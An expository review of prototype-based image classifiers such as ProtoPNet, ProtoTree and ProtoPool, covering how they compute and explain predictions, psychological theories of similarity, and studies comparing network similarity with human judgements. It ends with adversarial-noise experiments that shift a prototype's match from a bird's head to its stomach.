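# Prototype-based explanations and human judgements of similarity

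## How a prototype-based classifier reaches and explains a prediction

A prototype-based classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a new input to a class by comparing it with stored examples, and explains the assignment by showing the examples that matched. The stored examples and the model's numerical representations of them are its prototypes. Most such models work on images. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, the model outputs the name of a species and shows parts of the photograph, such as the head and wing, beside similar parts from training photographs. Because the model computes the similarity, the explanation informs a person only to the extent that the model's measure matches what people see as similar.

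Explaining a decision by similar past cases is much older than neural networks. Doctors do it, and so do simple computer programs that use k-nearest neighbours, a method that stores labelled examples and gives a new item the most common label among the few examples closest to it. In *This Looks Like That* (2018, presented at NeurIPS 2019), Chen, Li and colleagues built the idea into a modern image network. They partly modelled its reasoning on that of radiologists, who compare a suspected tumour in an X-ray with typical images of tumours. They wanted the network to reason in the way people describe their own reasoning.

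A prototype can represent a whole example or part of one. Oscar Li, one of Chen's co-authors, had earlier helped to build a network whose prototypes were whole images. That network needed a decoder to turn a prototype's numbers back into a picture, and Chen and colleagues report that the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when the training data were natural photographs. Comparing whole images is also coarse, since two sparrows may have similar heads but different wings. ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) therefore uses part-prototypes, each of which represents part of an image, such as a beak or a wing bar. Different parts of a new photograph can match different prototypes.

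Researchers test most of these models on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Birds suit the purpose because species share a body plan and differ in details, so people often explain an identification by pointing to a part. Chen and colleagues cropped the photographs to the birds, using the dataset's bounding boxes, and trained their network on species labels, without labelling the locations of parts such as beaks. They repeated the experiment on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models.

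### From photograph to species

ProtoPNet starts with a backbone, a network that turns an image into the numbers used for comparisons. Chen and colleagues took standard convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs, and added two small layers. The resulting network turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector, a list of numbers whose length the researchers chose from 128, 256 and 512. One photograph becomes 49 vectors, each corresponding to a position in the image. The space in which these vectors lie is called the latent space, and "patch" in this literature can mean either a vector or the piece of the picture at its position.

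A prototype is one more vector of the same length. ProtoPNet has ten for each species, 2,000 in all for CUB. For each prototype the network goes through the 49 positions and computes the squared Euclidean distance: subtract the two vectors number by number, square the differences and add them up. Call the result d. The network then turns d into a similarity score:

similarity score = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

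Without the small positive constant ε, the formula would reduce to log(1 + 1/d), which grows without limit as d approaches zero. The distance is squared, so a value of 0.02 corresponds to an ordinary distance of about 0.14. Researchers still treat the formula as a reference point. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), for example, begins its account of these networks with it.

If ε is 0.0001 and the logarithm is natural, a perfect match, with d at zero, scores about 9.2. The score falls to about 3.9 when d is 0.02, 1.1 when d is 0.5, and 0.4 when d is 2. Reducing d from 2 to 0.5 adds only 0.7 to the score, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0.02 adds 2.8. Very close matches therefore score much higher than the rest, most of which have nearly equal scores.

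Each prototype now has 49 scores, one for each position, which together form its activation map. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest score, which measures how strongly the prototype is present somewhere in the photograph. The rest of the calculation doesn't use the position of that score. To show where it came from, Chen and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and draw a box around the highest-scoring region.

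The classifier then computes a weighted sum of similarity scores for each species. For example, two species might have three prototypes each, all with a weight of 1 towards their own species. A photograph lies at squared distances of 0.02, 0.5 and 2 from the prototypes of species A, and at 0.5, 0.5 and 2 from those of species B. Species A gets 3.9 + 1.1 + 0.4 = 5.4 points and species B gets 1.1 + 1.1 + 0.4 = 2.6. Species A's whole lead comes from one close match. A standard function, the softmax, converts the totals into probabilities.

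Chen and colleagues show the same kind of scoring sheet for a real test photograph, which the network correctly classified as a red-bellied woodpecker. The sheet shows that species alongside the red-cockaded woodpecker.

| Species and prototype | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied, head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied, wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied, third on display | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
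| Red-bellied, total over all prototypes | | | 32.736 |
| Red-cockaded, first on display | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded, second on display | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded, third on display | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| Red-cockaded, total over all prototypes | | | 16.886 |

If ε is again 0.0001, the score of 6.499 for the head would correspond to a squared distance of about 0.0014, and the score of 2.452 in the competing species to about 0.094. The three comparisons shown for the red-bellied woodpecker add up to 16.9 points, roughly half of the total. The rest comes from prototypes that the published figure leaves out. A complete explanation includes all of the species' prototypes, and explaining why the bird was not classified as another species also requires the prototypes of the other species.

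### How training produces the prototypes

Nobody picks the prototypes by hand. Training finds them, in three stages that can repeat.

The first stage adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together by gradient descent, the usual method of changing a network's numbers in small steps to reduce a measure of error. The weights in the final sum stay fixed during this stage, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. In the example with two species, the negative weights subtract half of B's 2.6 points from A and half of A's 5.4 from B, leaving A with 4.1 and B with about −0.1. A photograph that is too close to the prototypes of the wrong species therefore lowers the right species' score, and training corrects this by moving the photograph and those prototypes apart.

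The measure of error has three terms. Cross-entropy, the standard one for classifiers, grows when the network gives the correct species a low probability. The cluster cost is the average, over all training photographs, of the smallest squared distance between any of a photograph's 49 vectors and any prototype of its own species. Reducing it pulls patches towards prototypes of their own species. The separation cost is the same average calculated with the prototypes of all other species and given a minus sign, so reducing it pushes patches away from those prototypes. Two constants set how heavily the cluster and separation costs are weighted relative to cross-entropy.

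The cluster cost requires only that one patch of each photograph be near one of ten prototypes. Neither cost measures how patches look to a person, since vectors are moved together or apart according to species labels. Chen and colleagues aim for a latent space in which semantically similar parts are close together, and there is some reason to expect one, because the heads of one species look alike and help to identify it. But training on labels favours any grouping that separates the classes. *PIP Net* (2023), which introduces a later model of this family, gives the example of a class of pictures that contain a sun or a dog, for which a network could learn one prototype that covers both.

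After the first stage, a prototype is a point in latent space with no image attached. The second stage, projection, gives it one. For each prototype, the procedure searches all patches of all training photographs of the same species, finds the patch whose vector is nearest, and replaces the prototype with that vector. The prototype is then the latent representation of a patch from a real photograph, so no decoder is needed to generate an image for it.

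Overwriting 2,000 vectors could damage the classifier, but Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the damage. It mainly assumes that projection moves the prototypes only a little relative to their distances from the patches of the test image. The total of the correct class then falls, and that of any other class rises, by at most m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much movement the assumptions allow. A correct prediction therefore stays correct after projection if its class leads the runner-up by at least twice that amount. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is between about 13.9 and 16.2 points, depending on δ. This is a large lead, about the size of the gap between the two woodpeckers, so the theorem covers only confident predictions. It also assumes weights of 1 and 0 in the final sum,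 whereas the first stage of training uses 1 and −0.5.

The third stage keeps the backbone and the prototypes fixed and adjusts the weights of the final sum. A penalty pushes the weights between prototypes and other species from −0.5 towards zero, to reduce arguments by elimination of the form "this is species A because it does not resemble species B". This stage produced the weights between 1.0 and 1.2 in the woodpecker sheet.

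Using prototypes slightly reduces accuracy. With a ResNet-34 backbone, ProtoPNet classified 79.2% of cropped CUB photographs correctly, compared with 82.3% for the same backbone without a prototype layer. The largest loss across six backbones was 3.5 percentage points, and with two older backbones ProtoPNet did better than the plain network. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to look at.

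### What projection guarantees

Projection guarantees that a prototype is a real patch. The picture of a woodpecker's head in the explanation comes from a training photograph of that species, and the calculation uses the vector that the backbone produced for that patch.

Projection ties a prototype to its source photograph, but it does not guarantee that a matching patch in a new photograph will look similar to a person. The new patch matches because its vector lies near the prototype's vector, which depends on what the backbone learned to preserve and discard. Two patches of similar colour but different shape may have nearby vectors, as may two patches that share a texture too fine for anyone to notice. The similarity score is a single number and does not show which features produced it.

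Chen and colleagues write that a high score means some patch lies close to the prototype in latent space, which follows from the formula. They then infer, with little discussion, that the photograph contains a part with a similar concept to the prototype's. This is an empirical claim that could hold for some prototypes and not others. They support it with examples. For one prototype, the nearest patches in the dataset were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another they were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. They report that the pattern holds generally, and that prototypes whose nearest patches come from a mixture of species usually show background and can be pruned automatically. The examples are encouraging, but the researchers chose and judged them themselves, and they explicitly set aside the task of measuring interpretability quantitatively.

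### ProtoTree and ProtoPool

Two thousand prototypes are a lot to read, and several later designs try to get by with fewer.

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree, a series of yes/no tests in which each answer selects the next test. Each test in their model, ProtoTree, checks whether a part-prototype is present anywhere in the photograph. For instance, the tree identifies a Scarlet Tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. During training the tests are soft. The network finds the patch nearest to the prototype, computes e to the power of minus the unsquared distance, and sends that share of the photograph down the "present" branch and the rest down the "absent" branch. Every leaf holds a set of class probabilities, and the prediction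 is their average over all leaves, weighted by the share that reaches each leaf. For display the researchers can harden the tree, so that a photograph follows "present" whenever the share exceeds one half, or equivalently when the distance is below about 0.69. The hardened tree agreed with the soft one on 98.7% of CUB test images. It has about 202 prototypes after pruning, and a single prediction passes through eight of them on average. Projection happens once, after training, and left accuracy practically unchanged because the prototypes were already very close to real patches.

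ProtoTree reached 82.2% accuracy on CUB against ProtoPNet's 79.2%, but the two results are not directly comparable because ProtoTree's backbone was pretrained on a large collection of plants and animals, and ProtoPNet's on ImageNet. After looking through various trees, Nauta and colleagues wrote that people's perception of similarity could differ from the model's scores, since it was not always clear why an image had scored as highly similar to a prototype. They also found tests that relied on the background, such as a green leaf that separated Gray Catbirds from Black Terns. They count it as a merit of the design that such a bias becomes visible, which is true provided that the person looking at the tree realises that the leaf is what matched.

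ProtoPool keeps the weighted sum but lets species share prototypes. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) observed that the Prothonotary Warbler and the Wilson's Warbler both have yellow feathers, which ProtoPNet would have to learn separately for each species. Their model has one pool of 202 prototypes for CUB, from which each species fills up to ten slots. At the start of training, every prototype has the same probability, 0.005, of filling any given slot. The Gumbel-Softmax, a mathematical technique, lets gradient descent shift these probabilities until one prototype in each slot has a probability near 1, and an extra loss term penalizes filling two of a species' slots with the same prototype. Projection then searches the photographs of every species that shares the prototype, so the patch shown as evidence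 for one warbler may come from a photograph of another. With the same ResNet-34 backbone, ProtoPool scored 80.3% with 202 prototypes, and ProtoPNet scored 79.5% with 1,655.

Rymarczyk and colleagues also changed how prototypes are scored. A prototype of plain background can match almost every patch of a photograph and still get a high maximum score. ProtoPool therefore subtracts the average score over all positions from the highest one, so a prototype scores well only if it matches one area and not the rest. In their example of a striped wing, the highest score is 6.10 and the average is 0.52, which leaves 5.58. This "focal similarity" favours compact, distinctive parts. However, a high score does not establish that a person would agree that the part resembles the prototype, because the underlying distance is still ProtoPNet's.

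Other designs replace the distance itself. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) divides earlier models into those that use a logarithmic score, such as ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, and those that use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Moffett, Willard and colleagues, including two of ProtoPNet's original authors, found in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that the original model became much less sensitive to its training settings once they replaced the distance with an angular measure. Researchers justify the cosine measure by its better accuracy and easier training, so what counts as similar in these models is partly an engineering decision.

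### The argument for interpretability by design

Proponents of prototype-based classifiers argue against post-hoc explanations, which are computed after the fact for a network that has no explanation built in. One common type, the saliency map, colours the pixels that most affected the output. Another type fits a simple model to imitate the complex one and then explains the simple model. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2022) objects that the original network does not use such explanations when it makes a prediction, so they may be unfaithful to what it computes. For example, a saliency map may colour a bird's beak when the network relied on something else, and the person looking at the map has no easy way to find out.

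ProtoPNet computes its prediction from the same comparisons it presents as its explanation. The 7.669 points for the woodpecker's head are a term in the sum that decided the species, so removing that prototype would lower the total by exactly that amount. The explanation doesn't come from a second model, so nobody has to check that two models agree. Chen and colleagues contrast ProtoPNet with attention models, which highlight the regions that a network weighted most heavily. An attention model can show that the wing counted, but ProtoPNet can also show which wing from the training images it matched. One could search an ordinary network for training patches that strongly activate some part of it and present those as prototypes, but they would have played no role in the prediction.

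Nauta and colleagues argue that a person can inspect the whole ProtoTree model before it classifies anything, because the tree is small enough to print out. After a mistake, the person can follow the path through the tree to the test that went wrong.

*This looks like what?*, a survey of the field by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), gives the usual grounds for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final step is a simple weighted sum, the sum contains only prototype scores, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Anyone can verify the first two from the architecture. The third depends on whether people find the prototypes and the matches to them meaningful, which the architecture can't settle. The backbone that produces the vectors is the same sort of network that proponents call a black box elsewhere. An explanation can therefore report the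 model's scores faithfully and still mislead. For example, someone who sees two birds' red heads side by side may conclude that the color mattered, when the short distance came from the shape of the bill.

### How widely researchers use these models

Elhadri and colleagues searched a citation database in January 2026 and found 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet. They kept only papers from 17 leading venues that present, apply or evaluate prototype-based models. This left 53 papers, 42 of them about images. The number published each year rose until 2023 and fell in 2024 and 2025. They suggest several possible reasons for the fall. Some are artefacts of the count, since four of the five surveys in the set date from 2023 and the database has errors. A more serious possibility is that research has stalled because the open problems are difficult.

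Elhadri and colleagues conclude that part-prototype models "are not yet widely adopted" and often come second to black-box models. This is more a specialist judgement than a statistic, since a count of papers at selective venues cannot measure use in hospitals or companies. But the obstacles they collect from the literature make it plausible: training is complicated, separate runs on the same data yield different prototypes, and performance degrades with noisy images. Moffett and colleagues, who call these networks a popular alternative to black boxes, also say they are hard to train and, because of the number of prototypes, hard to comprehend. Elhadri and colleagues also list the mismatch between the model's measure of similarity and people's judgements as an unsolved problem. Testing explanations with domain experts on real tasks would be the most direct way to see how much this mismatch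 matters, but they report that researchers rarely do so because of the cost and effort.

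## How human similarity is measured, and how far ordinary networks match it

The similarity gap is the difference between how similar a model scores two things and how similar people judge them to be. To measure it, researchers need data on human judgements. These are harder to measure than distances in a model's latent space, because two things can be alike in one way and different in another, and people attend to different features in different situations.

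### Similar in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar without saying in what respect is as incomplete as saying that something is "to the left of". At an airport, for example, a spectator may notice the shape, size and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares more about its weight, and a passenger about its owner and destination. Which bags are most alike depends on who compares them and when. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person would pair the first with the third.

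Goodman shows that counting the properties two things share cannot replace choosing a respect in which to compare them. If a property is just the class of things that have it, every pair of things shares the same number of properties. In a universe of three things, any two belong together to two classes, the class of those two and the class of all three. In a universe of n things, any two share 2^(n−2) classes, so with ten things every pair shares 256. Someone therefore has to decide which properties matter and how much, and in Goodman's view their importance varies with every shift of context and interest.

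In a prototype-based classifier, training determines which properties of an image patch affect the vector that the backbone produces. ProtoPNet's distance formula then weights every number in that vector equally. A person comparing two patches also chooses which properties to consider, usually without noticing, and may choose different ones.

Goodman adds that the word "similar" becomes superfluous once somebody names the respect in which two things are similar. To say that two birds are similar in having a red crown is only to say that both have a red crown. ProtoPNet's explanations show two patches and a similarity score but don't name the shared property, so the person has to guess it.

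Even when several things resemble one another, there may be no single shared property to guess. Goodman imagines three discs: one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Each pair has a colour in common, but no colour is common to all three. If the red and blue disc were a prototype, the blue and yellow disc would match it in blue, and the yellow and red disc would match it in red. Chen and colleagues inferred from a high similarity score that a photograph contains a part with a similar concept to the prototype's. That inference can fail because a prototype, like the red and blue disc, can have several good matches that don't all share one concept.

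### Tversky's contrast model

Psychologists had often represented similarity as nearness in a space, much as ProtoPNet does. Tversky (1977), in *Features of similarity*, questioned that approach on theoretical and empirical grounds and proposed the contrast model instead. It treats each object as a set of features. The features that two objects share add to their similarity, and the features that only one of them has subtract from it:

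similarity of a to b = θ · f(A ∩ B) − α · f(A − B) − β · f(B − A)

Here A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b. A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how much a set of features counts, and in the simplest case it is the number of features. The constants θ, α and β are weights.

Suppose a and b share four features, a has one feature of its own, and b has three. Suppose also that the model gives shared features a weight of 1, the distinctive features of the subject (the thing being compared) a weight of 0.8, and those of the referent (the thing it is compared with) a weight of 0.2. The similarity of a to b is then 4 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.6, and the similarity of b to a is 4 − 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. The results differ because the subject's distinctive features have more weight than the referent's.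 If both had a weight of 0.5, the similarity would be 2 in either direction.

People's judgements show this kind of asymmetry. Tversky's participants rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. In ordinary speech, people also prefer to use the more prominent or typical item as the referent, saying that an ellipse is like a circle or that a son resembles his father.

A latent distance is the same in both directions, so ProtoPNet's similarity score is too. How much this symmetry matters depends on the pair of objects. In the contrast model, the gap between the two directions is (α − β) times the difference between the objects' amounts of distinctive features, here 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The gap is zero when both objects have the same amount. This may be nearly true of two clear pictures of birds' heads, but it may not be true of a blurred wing and a sharp, richly patterned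 one.

The contrast model also allows some things to be more similar to themselves than other things are to themselves. In the example, a has five features and scores 5 when compared with itself, while b has seven and scores 7. ProtoPNet instead gives every perfect match the same score, whether the patch contains blank sky or a detailed head.

People attend more to common features when they judge how similar two things are than when they judge how different they are, so they can judge one pair to be both more similar and more different than another. Suppose one pair has six common and six distinctive features, and another has two of each. If similarity is the number of common features minus half the number of distinctive ones, the first pair scores 3 and the second scores 1. If difference swaps the weights, the scores are again 3 and 1. No distance measure can reproduce this, because a larger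 distance always means less similarity. The wording of a question can therefore change how well a model appears to agree with people.

The contrast model takes features as given, but people also have to work out which features of two objects correspond. Markman and Gentner (1993) proposed in *Splitting the Differences* that people do this by aligning the objects' structures. They distinguish alignable differences, which relate to the common structure, such as the different lengths of two birds' beaks, from nonalignable ones, which don't, such as a branch in one photograph that has no counterpart in the other. ProtoPNet does no such alignment, so a prototype taken from a head can match a patch of tail if their vectors are close. That match would seem strange to a person who lines up head with head.

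### The argument from human categorisation

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue that prototypes suit people as explanations for tabular data (records in rows and columns, such as loan applications). They start from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory that people classify an object by comparing it with a representative example, or "mental centroid", of the category. They argue that people have to translate an explanation based on decision boundaries or feature weights into such an example, but can use a prototype without this step.

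According to exemplar theory, a rival to Rosch's prototype theory, people compare a new object with many remembered members of a category and don't need an abstract average. Exemplar theory more easily explains why people accept a penguin as a bird, because a penguin is far from the average bird but close to other penguins. Experiments have not settled which theory is right. Some favour exemplar theory, especially for complex categories, and results are mixed on which theory fits better as people gain experience. Many psychologists think that people use both prototypes and exemplars.

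K-nearest neighbours resembles exemplar theory because it compares a new item with stored cases. ProtoPNet first learns points that sit near groups of patches, as averages would, but projection then replaces each point with one real patch, so its final prototypes are closer to exemplars despite their name.

Neither theory covers everything people do. Some experiments suggest that people rely on rules when items are easy to confuse and on remembered examples when they are distinct. Bird species are often easy to confuse, so a birdwatcher may well decide by a rule such as "black stripe through the eye". Rosch's theory also concerns whole categories, so part-prototypes need further support. For this, *PIP Net* appeals to recognition-by-components, the theory that people recognise an object by dividing it into parts.

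Even if people classify by similarity, they use their own sense of similarity. The argument therefore holds only if the model's measure agrees with theirs. Establishing that agreement requires measurements of the particular model, because no theory of human categorisation can show it.

Karolczak and Stefanowski cite a human study as evidence that presenting learned prototypical parts "truly enhances interpretability". The study, *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023), doesn't support so strong a claim. It compared several models that all show people image parts, with no group working without prototypes, so it could not measure whether prototypes helped. Participants accepted more than half of the prototypes from every model, but they judged at most 43% of any model's matches to be similar, which counts against the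 premise that the argument needs.

Karolczak and Stefanowski also cite a user study by Jeyakumar and colleagues (2020), which they say found that people preferred explanations by example to feature attributions and understood them better, with images, text and audio. This is better support for showing examples at all, but people can prefer examples, and even find them clear, when the model matched them for reasons people would not guess. Karolczak and Stefanowski later concede that the claimed cognitive benefits remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings.

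One answer to the problem of mismatch is that a visible mismatch can be useful, because a prototype that conflicts with a person's expectations surprises them into examining the prediction instead of quickly and intuitively accepting it. This seems right for obvious cases, such as a bird matched to a car's reflector. It doesn't work when two patches look alike to the person but the model matched them for another reason, because the person then sees nothing surprising.

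Their proposal for better distances is also in tension with the argument from psychology. They recommend computing distance from a network's internal states, so that two cases are closer the more the model treats them as equivalent for its decision. Such a distance would describe the model well. But two cases can be equivalent for a decision and look nothing alike, so using it could widen the similarity gap.

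### Collecting people's judgements

The simplest method is to show people two images and ask them to rate how similar they are. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, used this method on six sets of 120 photographs: animals, cars, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. Each set contains 7,140 pairs. Ten people rated each pair from 0, "not similar at all", to 10, "very similar", for a total of 428,400 ratings from more than 1,200 people.

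Pair ratings have two drawbacks. People may use the scale differently, and Davoodi and colleagues warn that fine-grained ratings are unreliable when people don't agree on what each option means. The number of pairs also grows roughly with the square of the number of images, so 50,000 images make about 1.25 billion pairs.

In other methods, people only make choices. In an odd-one-out task, they see three images and pick the one that fits least well. If they pick the third, they judge the first two to be more similar to each other than either is to the third. The third image also helps determine which features people compare. They group a penguin with a sparrow when the third image is a trout, but if it is a seal, some people may group the penguin with the seal because both swim.

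In *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, Roads and Love (2020) used a larger display, in which participants saw one image surrounded by eight others and picked the most similar and the second most similar. Each answer yields 13 comparisons, because the first choice is judged more similar than the other seven images and the second choice more similar than the remaining six. Roads and Love collected 384,277 answers from 5,572 people about the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

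Most random displays would have been uninformative, since few people have a settled view on, for example, whether a fire engine is more like a squid or a banana. Roads and Love therefore built a map from the answers gathered so far and used it to choose displays likely to be informative. The map, which they call a psychological embedding, places each image at a point so that the distances between points predict people's choices. The similarity of two images is e^(−10d), where d is the distance between them. The chance of choosing an image is its similarity to the central image divided by the sum of all the candidates' similarities to the central image. With only two candidates, at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 from the central image, people should choose the nearer one about 73% of the time.

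ProtoTree's formula for the presence of a prototype, e to the power of minus the distance, has the same shape. But Roads and Love fitted their distances to human choices, whereas ProtoTree learns its distances from species labels, so the shared formula doesn't make ProtoTree's distances a measure of human similarity judgements.

In both of these studies, people had to decide for themselves in what respect to compare the items. Roads and Love give the example of a beer bottle, which resembles cigarettes because both are age-restricted and a soda because both are drinks. Averaging over many people hides such differences without removing them. Goodman was willing to accept laboratory results as a standard measure of sensory similarity if several methods agreed, but he thought that such results create a measure more than they reflect one. A network that matches such data agrees with people's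 judgements under the conditions in which the data were collected.

### How close ordinary networks came

Peterson and colleagues ran their photographs through networks trained to classify ImageNet and took the list of numbers each photograph produced in the last layer before the class outputs. For each pair of photographs, they multiplied the two lists number by number and added up the products. They calculated how much of the variation in people's ratings these sums explained, on a scale from 0 to 1. VGG, a network design from 2014, explained the most in every set of photographs.

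They also tried giving each of the network's features its own weight, fitted to the human ratings:

similarity of i and j = w₁ · f₁(i) · f₁(j) + w₂ · f₂(i) · f₂(j) + …

Here f₁(i) is the value of the first feature for photograph i, and w₁ is that feature's weight. Reweighting makes some existing features count for more without creating new ones, much like a person deciding to attend to shape and ignore the background.

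| Photographs | Consistency of human ratings | Unweighted network | Reweighted, new photographs | Reweighted, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Cars | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

The test on new photographs is stricter than the test on new pairs, whose photographs could have appeared in other pairs during fitting. Reweighting still helped in every set when the photographs were wholly new, though it added only 0.07 for cars. People's ratings of fruits were also far less consistent than their ratings of animals (see the consistency column), which limits how well any model could predict the fruit ratings.

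The unweighted network also missed much of the structure in people's judgements. When Peterson and colleagues grouped the animals by similarity, the human ratings produced distinct clusters and a sensible family tree, but the network's similarities did not. Reweighting restored most of this structure. In a second experiment, 2,880 people learned to sort new photographs into groups that a computer had formed from the similarities. When the groups were based on the network's features, people learned them more easily if the similarities had been reweighted, so the fitted weights are relevant beyond the rating task.

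But the weights did not carry over from one kind of object to another. Weights fitted to animals explained 0.02 of the variation for furniture, compared with 0.19 for the unweighted network. This would be expected if, as Goodman held, different properties matter for different things. Peterson and colleagues offer a more technical reason, which could also be true: there are thousands of features, and one kind of object provides information about only a few of them.

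Fitting the weights to all six sets at once raised the explained variation from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues report similar results when they fitted five sets and predicted the sixth. However, some of those results are hard to reconcile with the others. The value for fruits, for example, is 0.63, which is higher than the consistency of the human ratings and well above the 0.36 from weights fitted to other fruits.

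Roads and Love tested twelve networks by measuring the share of human comparisons each one ordered correctly, where guessing would get 50%. ResNet50 did best on the full set, with 75.2%. Their map of human choices reached 80.7%, but it was fitted to those same choices. Part of the remaining error comes from disagreement among people, so no model should be expected to reach 100%.

More accurate classifiers did not match human similarity judgements better. ResNet152, a much deeper version of ResNet50, did no better than ResNet50, and the more complex Inception-ResNetV2 reached only 65.2%. Roads and Love conclude that early progress on ImageNet brought networks closer to human judgements but later progress did not. A more accurate backbone therefore does not necessarily give a prototype-based classifier matches that make more sense to people.

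Cosine similarity ordered more comparisons correctly than Euclidean distance for every network. The scores were 75.2% and 69.0% for ResNet50, and 74.4% and 63.1% for VGG16. The result also applies to the squared Euclidean distance used in ProtoPNet, because squaring leaves the order unchanged. This is a reason to prefer cosine measures apart from accuracy or ease of training. However, Peterson and colleagues found that Euclidean distance gave practically the same results as their own measure. They had first put all features on a common scale, which may explain the difference.

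The networks in the two studies date from 2012 to 2018, so the figures may not hold for newer designs. Both studies also compared whole photographs rather than parts such as beaks, and they describe networks before the retraining that a prototype-based classifier does on its own task's labels. The results are still relevant to part-prototype models because many of those use a ResNet backbone. Davoodi and colleagues, for instance, used ResNet-18 for all the classifiers they compared.

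### Why class labels can pull unlike parts together

Much of the similarity gap may come from the retraining. *PIP Net* hypothesizes that the main cause is training that controls prototypes only at the class level. Earlier models assume that images of the same class contain the same prototypes, which can be false.

In the paper's example, clip-art pictures show two children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad if it contains neither. A person would want two prototypes for the happy class, one for the sun and one for the dog.

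Suppose a network like ProtoPNet has only one prototype for happy pictures. Its cluster cost falls when some patch of each happy picture moves closer to that prototype. The patch is likely to be the sun in one picture and a dog in another. Since training can change the backbone, it can bring both patches to a squared distance of, for example, 0.02 from the prototype, where each would score about 3.9. The network then classifies both pictures correctly, and no term in the training loss penalises this. If projection picks a sun as the prototype's image, the explanation for the picture with a dog is that the dog looks like the sun, which is faithful to the network's calculation.

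A second prototype makes the sensible solution possible but doesn't enforce it, because the cluster cost counts only the nearest prototype of the class. The danger is greatest when designers limit the number of prototypes to keep explanations short.

The clip-art example shows what the training objective permits, but not how often it happens. Davoodi and colleagues came across a case with real photographs when they trained TesNet, a relative of ProtoPNet, on seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives, with one prototype per group. The model reached about 88% accuracy, but its prototypes bore very little resemblance to the patches they matched. They explain that such a model only has to place an image closer to the right class's prototype than to the others, so the match itself can be poor. They noticed this while preparing their experiments and did not test it systematically, but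 it is what we would expect from the argument.

But learning labels can also bring a network closer to human judgement, because ImageNet's labels mostly group things that people also find alike, such as one strawberry with another. In both comparisons of ordinary networks, the ones trained with labels mostly agreed with people better than the one trained without them.

Species labels are a less reliable guide to which birds look alike to people. A male red-winged blackbird is black with red shoulders, and the female is streaked brown. Because they share a label, training rewards a network for representing them as similar, or at least for finding a common detail that few people would notice. Herring gulls and California gulls look almost the same to most people, but the separation cost pushes their patches apart.

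## Experiments that alter an image and watch the similarity score

A network trained on species labels may give similarity scores that differ from people's judgements. One way to check is to alter a photograph in a known way and see how the scores change. This needs no ratings from volunteers as long as everyone can agree on how the alteration looks. For example, if two versions of a photograph look the same to a person, a measure that matched human judgement would give them nearly the same scores.

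### A condition with two directions

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) sets out two conditions that must hold for people to understand ProtoPNet's explanations. Image patches that the network scores as similar must look similar to people, and patches that look similar to people must get a high similarity score.

They argue for the condition by comparing the network with a person who explains a decision. Someone may justify identifying a bird by saying that its head looks like another bird's, but the listener can follow only if she also finds the heads similar, and for the same reasons. If the network's similarity score depends on something else, she would have to interpret the latent vectors, which people can't read.

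Meeting the condition isn't enough for the argument, because two heads can look alike to a person for one reason and get a high similarity score for another. The condition is also stricter than everyday communication requires, since two people comparing birds don't agree about every pair. A single counterexample therefore shows that the condition isn't met, but not that the explanations are useless.

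### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

To test whether a high score implies visible similarity, Hoffmann and colleagues started with bird photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head correctly matched the head in the photograph. They then searched by computer for noise that would lower the prototype's score at the head and raise it at the stomach. The noise could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%, too small a change for people to see.

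The search succeeded with all three backbones tested, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19. After the noise was added, the head prototype's similarity score for the stomach was higher than its earlier score for the head. In the examples shown, the network still classified the species correctly, so someone monitoring only its predictions would have noticed nothing wrong.

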